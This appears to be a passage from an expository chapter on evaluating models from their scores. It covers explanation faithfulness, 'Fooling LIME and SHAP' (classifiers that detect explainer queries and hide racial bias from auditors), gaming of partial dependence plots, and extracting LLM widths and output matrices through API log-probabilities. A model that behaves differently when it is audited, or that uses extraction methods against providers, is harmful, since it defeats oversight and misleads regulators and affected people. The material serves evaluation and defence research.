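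Plausibility is the easiest property of an explanation to judge, but the least useful to an evaluator. Madsen and colleagues warn that convincing but false explanations give people unsupported confidence in a model, and that people cannot tell whether an explanation is true by looking at it.

### Tests that need only scores

The most direct test is whether the explanation predicts the model's scores on altered inputs that were not used to produce it. Near (0.5, 0.3), the example classifier's score for A rises by 0.534 per unit of $x_1$ and falls by 0.178 per unit of $x_2$. An explanation made of these two slopes predicts a score of 0.697 at (0.4, 0.4), and the model returns 0.690. At (0.15, 0.65) it predicts 0.519, and so the label A, but the model returns 0.450 and the label B. The explanation is accurate for small changes but wrong about a larger one that flips the label, so the evaluator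 should report the range of changes over which it held.

The result also depends on where the fresh inputs come from. Some of them should be real, because if they all come from the same random procedure as the original samples, the test shows only that the explanation fits artificial inputs of that kind.

In a *deletion test*, the evaluator removes the features with the highest attributions and checks whether this changes the score more than removing random features does. On the example classifier, setting $x_1$ to zero moves the score much further than setting $x_2$ to zero, so an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first passes. The test is partly circular for occlusion, because the first deletion repeats a query already used to produce the ranking. A reasonable explanation can also fail the test. In the earlier loan example, Shapley values credit both the payslip and the tax return, yet removing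 either one alone leaves the score unchanged.

Madsen and colleagues describe a further weakness of deletion as a common challenge, which is that the shortened inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. A photograph with grey holes may score lower because of the holes rather than because of what they cover. The model's owner can reduce this problem by training it on incomplete inputs, but an outsider can only try several replacements for the deleted parts and check whether the ranking stays the same.

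Repeating the explanation with a new random seed shows how much of it is sampling noise. If the evaluator estimates the Shapley value of $x_1$ from a single random order of the features, the result is 0.318 or 0.343, depending on the order. The effect of changing the baseline is harder to interpret, since an attribution can legitimately change, and even switch sign, with the comparison. Stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a program that ignored the model and always printed the same attributions would be perfectly stable.

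Comparing two methods has a similar limit. Occlusion and Shapley values gave different results for the patient with fever and cough because they measure different things. Such a difference is a warning when both methods are meant to measure the same thing. Matching results are reassuring only if the methods don't share a weakness, and LIME and SHAP share the weakness of relying on artificial inputs.

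### Models that behave differently when explained

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited that weakness. They imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory classifier and must let a regulator query it. The company's model uses a detector, which the researchers trained on real records and altered copies of them, to judge whether each input is real. The model sends inputs that the detector judges real to a biased classifier that decides by race or gender alone, and the rest to a harmless classifier that decides by an irrelevant feature.

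The detector can easily spot LIME's inputs because the tested version of LIME adds random noise to every feature. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) point out in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that this can produce, for example, ages that are not whole numbers. Kernel SHAP replaces some features with values from a background dataset, which leaves subtler traces.

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on records of 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, on crime data for 1,994 US communities and on 1,000 German credit applications. The table shows how often the sensitive feature lost first place in the explanation, and how often the model built to fool SHAP still gave the biased classifier's answer on real records. (The model built to fool LIME always did.)

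| Dataset | LIME | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features | Same answers as the biased classifier (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the irrelevant feature's went from 0 to 0.42. The attack on SHAP was less complete. It also had a drawback for the company, since on the communities data a quarter of the real decisions no longer matched the biased classifier's.

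Several of the tests above would have missed this. Drawing more LIME samples would have confirmed its explanation, because the harmless classifier does control the scores on such samples. Slack and colleagues varied the width of LIME's weighting from 0.15 to 0.95 times the square root of the number of features, and the attack worked equally well throughout. Changing SHAP's background data from 10 clusters to 5 or 15 made no difference, and a background of zeros made the deception stronger. Comparing methods would have helped, since the models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Using the explanation to predict the model's answers on real records would have immediately shown that it was false.

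*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks. But if the model's owner has a reason to cheat, an evaluator still should not rely on LIME or SHAP to conclude that the model is fair, because the owner can adapt the detector to a known defence.

Partial dependence plots have the same weakness. According to Xin and colleagues, guidelines for US insurance regulators expect insurers that set rates with tree-based models to provide plots of how each variable affects the prediction. To compute the plot at age 20, every driver's age is set to 20, which creates 20-year-olds who have held a licence for thirty years. A dishonest developer can build a model that detects these impossible drivers and gives them whatever predictions produce the desired average.

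Suppose that 40% of the rows still look real when every age is set to 20, and that the model predicts an average of 0.30 claims for them. The insurer wants the plot to show 0.15, so it has the model return 0.05 for the other 60% (0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15). If the insurer reaches 0.15 at every age in this way, the plot is flat, but real young drivers still pay premiums based on a prediction of 0.30.

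Xin and colleagues flattened the plots for the driver's age and the vehicle's value in a single model using French car-insurance data, and did the same for age and race using COMPAS data. In both cases the model kept almost all of its original predictions on real records. Driver's age had a correlation of 0.92 with another variable in the insurance data, but in a simulation with six features, correlations of 0.3 between each pair were enough for the attack to work.

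An ICE plot would probably reveal the trick, because each driver's curve would jump to the false value at the age where the altered record stops looking real. The evaluator could also compare the plot with the model's average prediction for actual 20-year-olds. A gap would be suspicious but not conclusive, since actual 20-year-olds also have less driving experience.

The data used to make the plot can also be false. In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) altered the dataset, without changing the model, until the curve took the shape they wanted. An evaluator should therefore check where the owner's dataset came from before accepting it.

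Plots can also mislead when nobody has manipulated the model or data, and not only because opposite effects average out. Hansen and Loftus point out that a plot can hide discrimination that works through another variable. If women have had fewer chances to gain experience, and the model gives higher scores for experience, then a plot that varies gender while holding experience fixed leaves out that disadvantage. The plot accurately shows how the model treats gender at a given level of experience, but not whether the hiring process is fair.

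### Cues that nobody suspects

Evaluators also use explanations to look for *spurious cues*, features that accompany the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal such cues to someone who does not know what to look for. They planted three cues in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class. The images were photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and X-rays of hands, from which the model had to judge the stage of bone development.

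To check whether a model had learned a cue, they added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many it then put in the cue's class. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of the images switched and normal if fewer than 10% did.

They then compared heat maps from four attribution methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity measure on which identical images score 1 and random ones close to 0. For models that relied on the hospital tag in the hand X-rays, similarity averaged between 0.65 and 0.81, so the maps did find the tag when the image contained it. But maps for normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. In the dog photographs the two ranges were almost the same, at 0.71 to 0.88 for models that used the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for those that did not. A bright spot on the tag was therefore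 poor evidence that the model used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone who knew about it.

An experiment with 200 people gave a similar result. Participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, and most groups also saw some kind of explanation. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Without a warning about spurious cues, those who saw explanations gave models that relied on such cues a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. After a warning, only one method brought the median down to 2. That method tests a concept the user chooses, so the user must already suspect the right cue.

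All the methods in this study need white-box access, and LIME and SHAP were not among them, so the result applies to score-based explanations only by analogy. The main difficulty is the same, though, because an attribution can highlight a hospital tag only if the evaluator explains an image that has one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more positive conclusion, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. LIME's detection of the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier is a favourable case because the word was common and visible.

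### What the impossibility theorem proves

Some attributions cannot be used to answer the questions people have about a model, even when the model wasn't built to mislead and the attributions are calculated exactly. For example, three models could each take one feature $t$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first model's score rises steadily as $t$ increases. The second model's score rises until $t = 0.8$ and then stays level. The third model's score rises to 0.90 at $t = 0.8$ and then falls.

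| Model | Score at the baseline | Score at the input | Shapley value | Score at $t = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Level | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Falling | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

With one feature, the Shapley value is the difference between the two scores, so it is 0.30 for all three models. Someone who takes it as advice to increase $t$ would be right about the first model, waste their effort on the second and do harm on the third.

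*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this observation into a general theorem about every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions sum to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties in its usual form, which replaces features independently of one another. *Integrated gradients*, a white-box method that adds up gradients along the path from the baseline to the input, also has both under mild smoothness conditions.

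The inference in question concerns a single feature $j$. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be two ways in which the output might behave as that feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value while the others stay fixed. For example, $g_0$ might be rising and $g_1$ falling. The evaluator sees only the attributions and has some rule for choosing between the two, possibly with a random element. The rule's *specificity* is its lowest probability of choosing $g_0$ over all models in the class that follow $g_0$. Its *sensitivity* is its lowest probability of choosing $g_1$ over all models that follow $g_1$. The theorem states that, for every such rule,

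$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A person who ignored the model and chose $g_1$ with probability $\tau$ would have a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which sum to 1. This is what "no better than random guessing" means here. The claim is about the worst models in the class, so it does not imply that SHAP is wrong for half of all ordinary models.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must give some weight to nearby values outside the interval of width $2\delta$. Second, the class of possible models must contain functions that follow $g_0$ or $g_1$ inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this second condition when $g_0$ and $g_1$ are piecewise linear. Models known to be linear do not meet it, and for them SHAP gives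 the right direction.

The proof generalises the table. Given any behaviour near the input, Bilodeau and colleagues change the function further away so that the attribution takes any value they choose. Two models with opposite behaviour near the input can therefore have the same attribution, and no rule that uses only the attribution can distinguish them. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the construction can leave the other features' functions unchanged.

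The theorem does not apply to LIME and occlusion because they are not complete. It also does not apply when an evaluator knows something more about the model, such as that its score never falls as income rises.

A worst-case result might have little bearing on typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. One of their families of models has the form $f(t) = at^2 - t$. For an input of 1 and a baseline of −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the attribution is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope at the input is $2a - 1$. If $a$ follows a standard normal distribution, the attribution and slope have opposite signs for 31% of models. Always guessing that the function is falling at the input would also be wrong for 31% of models, so the sign of the attribution adds almost nothing.

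They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature, within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method did about as poorly as guessing, although using single pixels as features made the test severe.

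### Asking the model directly

One query at $t = 1.1$ distinguishes the three models in the table. An attribution combines the model's behaviour near the input and its behaviour at a distant baseline into one number, whereas a direct query measures only the change in question. If a rejected applicant asks whether a higher income would help, the evaluator can raise the income in the application and read the new score.

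Direct queries can give a guaranteed answer if the evaluator knows how quickly the score can change as a feature changes. Suppose the score never changes by more than the feature does, and the evaluator wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can change the score by 0.01 or more. Five queries, at steps of 0.01, can rule this out. If the score changed by 0.01 anywhere in that range, it would also change by at least 0.005 at the nearest of the five points, so if none of them shows any change, the answer is no. This assumes exact scores without noise or rounding.

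The number of queries needed rises quickly when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 random queries would detect this kind of sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. Testing the ten features one at a time would take only 50 queries but would miss effects that appear only when features change together.

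Simple counts would also have settled the two cases above in which explanations failed. The COMPAS model that fooled LIME classed every African-American defendant as high risk and nobody else, so comparing its outputs on real records by race would have revealed the rule. Adebayo and colleagues used a direct test that needs only labels to establish which models relied on the hospital tag. But both counts can detect only cues that someone has thought to check.

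### The defence of post-hoc explanation

A *post-hoc* explanation is produced after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be explained. The best argument for such explanations is that they can suggest what to test. Madsen and colleagues, who are critical of existing methods, note that fairness statistics measure only attributes that someone has already listed. They cite an investigation that found a hospital accepting only applicants with programming experience for a job typing patient data into a computer, a requirement that standard checks for bias by race or gender would not have covered.

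Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that approximate explanations can be valuable in science if their users state their limits and test what they suggest, just as scientists routinely learn from models they know to be simplified. The main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. The best classifier relied on two less-studied cell types and on nerve structures, rather than on the insulin-producing beta cells that most theories emphasise. Attributions also drew the researchers' attention to fat cells near the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distance between the fat cells and the clusters directly and found that it was shorter in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass.

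The final measurement did not depend on the explanation being faithful. If the attributions had been wrong, the distances would probably have shown no difference, and the researchers would have lost some time. Oh acknowledges that the argument rests mainly on this one study and leaves open how accurate an explanation has to be.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a faithful explanation of an accurate model need not reveal how the world works, although scientists often infer that it does. This holds even if the predictions and the explanation are perfect. Accurate predictions show that the model's outputs match what happens, and faithfulness shows that the explanation matches the model. Neither shows that the model reaches its outputs in the way that nature does. For example, a barometer predicts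 storms, but a flawless account of its workings would describe a metal capsule and a spring, which do not cause storms. Oh and Jin conclude that explanations can supply candidate hypotheses, provided that theory or experiments from outside the model support them.

This standard is easier for an evaluator to meet than for a biologist, because the evaluator's claims are usually about the model and the outside evidence comes from more queries. If an explanation highlights a hospital tag, the evaluator can paste the tag onto other images and count how many change class. Even an unreliable explanation does little harm when used this way, since a false lead wastes only some queries. The serious risk comes from explanations that highlight nothing suspicious. Slack and colleagues produced such explanations for a classifier that decided by race alone, so an explanation of this kind is not a sufficient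 reason to approve a model or skip a direct test.

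## What scores reveal about the inside of a model

Attributions and direct queries describe how a model's scores respond to its inputs. An evaluator who also knows how the model is built can sometimes infer facts about its internals from the scores. For example, nearly every large language model ends with the same kind of calculation, and knowing this is enough for an evaluator to measure the width of the model's last layer from its scores.

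### The width of the last layer

Before scoring the next token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of $d$ numbers, the *hidden vector* $h$. It then multiplies this vector by an output matrix $W$, which has one row for each token, to get the logits:

$$z = Wh$$

The number $d$, called the model's *width*, is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens. Once an evaluator has $d$ independent lists of logits, every further list is a weighted sum of those $d$ lists.

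Take a toy model with five tokens and a width of two, whose output matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 1). Three prompts give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits of the five tokens | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, −1, 4 | −3.44, −2.44, −1.44, −5.44, −0.44 |
| Second | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 2, 2, 4 | −2.35, −4.35, −2.35, −2.35, −0.35 |
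| Third | (3, 2) | 3, 2, 5, 1, 8 | −5.06, −6.06, −3.06, −7.06, −0.06 |

The third list of logits is the sum of the first two, so the three lists span only two dimensions. But each log-probability in the third row is about 0.7 higher than the sum of the corresponding values in the first two rows, because softmax subtracts a different constant from each prompt's logits. That constant adds a dimension, so an evaluator who ignored it would report a width of three. Subtracting each list's mean removes the constant. For the first prompt, this gives −0.8, 0.2, 1.2, −2.8 and 2.2 from either the logits or the log-probabilities, and the third list is again the sum of the first two.

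With a real model, the evaluator collects more than $d$ lists and computes their *singular values*, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. In exact arithmetic, every singular value after the $d$-th would be zero. Rounding makes them small but nonzero, so the evaluator looks for the sharpest drop to estimate $d$. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested the method on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). It gave the correct value, 8,192, for LLaMA 65B and was off by at most one for four of the others. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model had only 757 effective dimensions at the precision they used. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model uses, which may be fewer than it has.

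Inferring a model's width from its scores assumes that a single linear step turns a narrow vector into a longer list of scores. Inception-v3 has 2,048 values before its last step but only 1,000 classes, so its width doesn't limit how many dimensions the scores span and can't be inferred from them. A non-linear step after the matrix could also remove this limit in a language model.

### Measuring commercial models

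No commercial interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned a full list of logits. OpenAI's returned the top five log-probabilities and accepted a *logit bias*, a number that the user adds to the logit of a chosen token. With these two features, a user could work out every logit relative to that of one reference token. In the toy model's first prompt, token 5 has the highest score. Adding 10 to the logit of token 4 raises its log-probability to −0.01 and lowers that of token 5 to −5.01. Token 4 is now 5 ahead, so without the added 10 it would be 5 behind, which matches their logits of −1 and 4. Each response contains five scores, so one query can measure four tokens against a fifth.

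With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured five of its models. OpenAI confirmed every width but asked them not to publish two.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of finding the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
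| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently worked out much the same method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and each corrupted response adds a false dimension. About 500 corrupted responses would explain the difference. The measurement alone supports only an upper limit. Using too few prompts makes the estimate too low, because a thousand lists cannot span more than a thousand dimensions. An owner can also inflate the result on purpose. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding random values to its hidden vector.

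The same data yield the output matrix $W$, but only up to an unknown mixing of its columns. For example, doubling every entry of $W$ and halving every hidden vector leaves all the logits unchanged. More generally, the method recovers $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $d \times d$ matrix. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, $W$ has about 410 million entries and $G$ has 17 million. Carlini and colleagues proved that no set of queries can determine $W$ exactly in a standard language model, because another model with a different $W$ would return the same scores. After they chose the best $G$ for ada, the typical error in an entry was 0.0005, compared with about 0.02 for random weights.

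According to their blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team notified the companies in December 2023. After a 90-day wait, Google and then OpenAI restricted queries that combine log-probabilities with a logit bias. This made the method more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

Many providers have since removed both features. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what can still be inferred when an interface returns only the log-probability of the token it has just drawn. They sent strings of unlikely characters, which spread the model's probability over many tokens, and repeated each prompt up to a million times until enough of the prompts had tokens in common. Across 32 open models, their estimates of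 width were off by 23% on average, with four exact and twelve within 10%. A typical run used about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 at ten cents per million. That was still too few for Llama-3.1-8B, whose estimated width fell well short of the true 4,096. The method does not work on models that return no log-probabilities.

Hiding the scores does not fully protect a model if users can still influence which token comes out. An evaluator can raise one token's bias until it becomes the answer, and the bias needed equals the gap between its logit and the highest logit. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when scores were available. Users who can only ban tokens can still learn their ranking by banning each answer in turn to get the next one. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable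 Language Model Signatures* that complete rankings from the small model Pythia 70M were enough to determine its width and roughly reconstruct its output matrix. Their proof assumes that hidden vectors follow a normal distribution, but real ones do so only approximately.

Rounding usually hides information, but it can also reveal how a model computes its scores. Each number format can store only certain values. If an evaluator finds one constant that, when added to every returned log-probability, gives values a format can store, the model probably uses that format. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 log-probabilities from a single response to find that GPT-4 computed its logits in a 32-bit format and GPT-4o in a 16-bit one. An interface that rounded its scores to two decimals would remove this evidence. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point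 Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered the constant that softmax normally hides by adding biases of different sizes and observing where rounding changed the answer. This took at most 52 queries for a pair of logits, and it requires a logit bias and knowledge of how the server does its arithmetic.

### Recovering small networks completely

An outsider can recover nearly all the weights of one family of small networks. Each *neuron* in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the *ReLU* function, $\max(0, a)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The output therefore consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks, and each kink is where a neuron switches on or off.

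Suppose a network has one input, two neurons and the output

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\, x - 1) - 2\max(0,\, 2x - 6)$$

The score's slope is 0 up to $x = 1$, then 3 up to $x = 3$, then −1. An evaluator can find the kinks by repeatedly halving any interval where the score's graph is not a straight line. The neurons switch at the kinks, $x = 1$ and $x = 3$, and the changes in slope there, +3 and −4, show how strongly each neuron affects the output.

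The evaluator still does not know which side of its kink each neuron is active on. A neuron $\max(0, 1 - x)$ with an output weight of 3 would also change the slope by +3 at $x = 1$. Each neuron could be active on either side, so there are four possible networks. Their slopes to the left of both kinks are 0, −3, 4 and 1. The observed slope is 0, so only the original combination fits.

Other ambiguities don't matter to someone who wants a working copy. The second neuron could be $\max(0, x - 3)$ with an output weight of −4, and the two neurons could come in either order. No query can distinguish these versions, because they give the same output for every input.

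When a network has several inputs, each kink becomes a boundary. Crossing the boundary of the neuron $\max(0, 3x_1 - x_2)$ changes the slopes for $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 3 to −1, which gives the neuron's weights up to scale. After recovering the first layer, the evaluator can calculate its outputs and repeat the procedure for the next layer. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes a difficulty in deeper layers. If a neuron in the previous layer is off near the boundary being measured, it outputs zero, so the measurement contains no information about the weight attached to it. The evaluator has to find another place where that neuron is on.

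The linear pieces appear in the logits but not in the probabilities, because softmax is nonlinear. An evaluator with scores should therefore look at differences between log-probabilities, which equal the differences between the corresponding logits.

The networks in these tests are tiny. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) used networks trained on small images of digits and clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each (at most 96 hidden neurons). Using only labels, it recovered every neuron except those that are never or almost never active. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs, but agreement could be different on real images, which random inputs do not resemble. *Normal Alignment* (2026), which also uses only labels, shrank its images to 8 × 8 pixels.

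Neurons in deep layers remain hard to recover even at this scale. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their method privileged access to the network's gradients, activations and weights. In eight runs on their largest ReLU network, the method recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer, but it recovered 51 to 57 when the network used Leaky ReLU, a variant that passes on a small share of each negative value. This fits the difficulty with switched-off neurons, since a leaky neuron never outputs exactly zero for a whole region of inputs.

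The efficient methods depend on numerical precision as much as on the kinks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that they typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, so they do not apply to its own larger image models, which compute in 16 bits. Language models add another obstacle because their input is words, and an evaluator cannot change a word by a thousandth as they could a pixel. Carlini and colleagues also point out that these methods cannot handle attention, a central component of current language models.

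### Identifying the source of a score

The limit that reveals a model's width can also identify the model. In the toy model, the log-probability of token 4 always equals twice that of token 1 minus that of token 3. For the first prompt, 2 × (−3.44) + 1.44 = −5.44. Another model's scores would almost certainly break this rule. A real model has tens of thousands of such rules, one for nearly every token beyond the first few thousand, so one full list of scores is enough to test whether it came from a suspected model. The tester needs that model's output matrix, or enough of its scores to reconstruct the rules, but not the prompt.

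In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues took a list of scores from a version of Pythia 70M saved partway through training. The scores satisfied the rules of that version and no other they tried, including those saved just before and after.

Someone who has learned these rules can invent scores that obey them, so a match does not rule out forgery. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) describe a stricter test in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last step, which places it on a sphere. The output matrix then stretches that sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse, which a forger would have to find. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough scores would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers, at the price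 of GPT-4 Turbo, it would have cost over $16 million, and the calculation afterwards would take thousands of years with known methods. The proof of difficulty covers only those methods, so a faster one could make forgery practical.

Both tests depend on unaltered weights and scores. A match is strong evidence that the scores came from one exact model, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that they came from an unrelated model. In the 2026 study of rankings, a single training step that changed no weight by more than 0.00013 left the new version unable to produce any of the tested rankings. A company that secretly resells an open model could therefore escape detection by fine-tuning it slightly. Defences that rewrite scores could also prevent a match. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which uses the order of the training data, is more suitable for altered descendants.

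The tests also need far more scores than most interfaces return. Distinguishing Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-trained version with a single ranking required the top 2,481 tokens in order, but Chauvin and colleagues found no endpoint that returned more than twenty.

### Membership in the training data

A *membership test* is a method for judging whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to its training texts, so the simplest test computes a text's average log-probability per token and classifies the text as a member if the average is above a threshold. But a text can also score highly because it is predictable. A standard legal notice might average −0.5 per token even if the model never trained on that copy, while an unusual poem that appeared once in the training data might average −4.

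Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several such methods on Pythia models, whose training data are public. In most settings the methods did barely better than guessing. Large models see most texts only once or a few times, which leaves a faint trace, and many texts outside the training data overlap heavily with texts inside it. Some earlier methods succeeded because the members all dated from before the model's training and the non-members from after, so a test could separate them by topic or date. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that classifiers that never queried the model could do better than the published tests on such data.

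The evaluator does not know what score the model would have given the text without training on it. Choosing at random which text to publish can provide a comparison. Suppose an author generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one chosen at random on a website and keeps the rest secret. If a model later scores the published string highest, the probability of this happening by chance is one in a thousand. However, the author has to prepare the strings before training, and the interface must score text that the user supplies. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues uses randomness in a similar way, but adds up weak traces from many texts instead of judging one.

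### Predicting errors from follow-up questions

Scores also carry information about the particular response a model is producing. If an evaluator can read the log-probabilities of a fixed set of $d + 1$ tokens, their differences generally determine the whole hidden vector, up to the same kind of unknown mixing as before. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used this to reconstruct hidden prompts. They trained a second model on the scores that Llama 2 Chat gave while answering two million known prompts. The second model used the scores for 64 tokens of each new answer to recover the prompt. It recovered 51% of prompts similar to its training examples word for word, but only 13% of prompts from a different collection, so the result depends on having training examples that resemble the target.

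Even a model's two highest logits can hold slightly more information than its text, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026), which compares them with longer lists of logits and with the model's hidden vectors.

*Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) applies this idea to errors. After the model answers a question, the evaluator asks it yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is confident in its answer, and records the probability of "yes" each time. A linear classifier trained on questions with known answers then learns which pattern of probabilities accompanies a mistake.

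If a model's probability of answering "yes" to a follow-up question is 0.99 after a correct answer and 0.90 after a wrong one, the text will nearly always be "yes", but the scores will separate the two cases. The follow-up answers therefore do not have to be true. A model that always claims to be confident can still be useful to the classifier if its scores differ when it is wrong.

Sam and colleagues found that these classifiers often predicted errors better than linear classifiers trained on the model's hidden vectors. Gulati and Wunder found that activations worked better than a single YES score. The two results are compatible because a series of questions gives the classifier more information than one question does. Both results depend on the models and tasks, so an evaluator should not assume that either kind of access is always better.

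The method works only if new questions resemble the ones used for training. A classifier trained on history questions may have learned a pattern that does not hold for mathematics, and an update to the model can change the pattern without warning. The evaluator therefore needs a new set of questions with known answers for each new use. If the interface returns no scores, the evaluator has to estimate the probability of "yes" for each follow-up question by repeated sampling.

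### From a weight to a mechanism

An evaluator who learns that a model has a width of 4,096 knows how many numbers enter its last step, but not what they represent or how the model computed them. A model that refuses dangerous requests can have the same width as one that helps with them.

The recovered output matrix is more detailed, but because of the unknown mixing, no single column corresponds to a particular part of the model. The method also stops at this matrix because the earlier layers are not linear, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to them. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) cites a proof that a language model meeting a stricter version of the dimension limit is equivalent to a much simpler model, so even meeting that limit does not show which steps produced the scores.

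Recovering a ReLU network reveals the most about the inside of a model, because the evaluator then has a working copy to inspect as if they had white-box access. If the network has only a few dozen neurons, they may be able to follow a prediction from input to output. They can also directly test what a neuron does by switching it off in the copy and seeing what changes. But for a large network such as Inception-v3, even all the weights are not enough to explain why it makes a particular prediction.

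## Why identical outputs do not settle the mechanism

A finite number of queries does not determine a model's *function*, which is its output for every possible input. Even the complete function would not determine the steps the model uses to compute it, so more queries can only help identify the function.

Exclusive-or (XOR) is a simple function that illustrates both gaps. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if they differ. Suppose a box returns 0, 1 and 1 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). It may compute XOR or OR, which returns 1 if at least one input is 1. A fourth query, at (1, 1), shows which function it computes, because XOR returns 0 there and OR returns 1.

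If the answer is 0, the evaluator knows the whole function but not how the box computes it. The box could look up the answer in a table of four entries, calculate $a + b - 2ab$, or compare the inputs and return 1 if they differ. All three give the same outputs until something inside breaks. Suppose one internal value in each box is stuck at zero: the entry for (1, 0) in the lookup table, the product $ab$ in the formula, and the result in the comparison.

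| Input | All three boxes, intact | Damaged lookup table | Damaged formula | Damaged comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The damaged lookup table makes one mistake and the damaged comparison makes two. The damaged formula returns 2, which is not a possible answer to XOR. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the outputs of the intact boxes.

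The three boxes compute the same function only when the inputs are zeros and ones, so an evaluator who may send other inputs could also use those to tell the boxes apart. At (0.5, 0.5), the formula returns 0.5, the comparison returns 0 and the lookup table has no entry.

### Moore's machines

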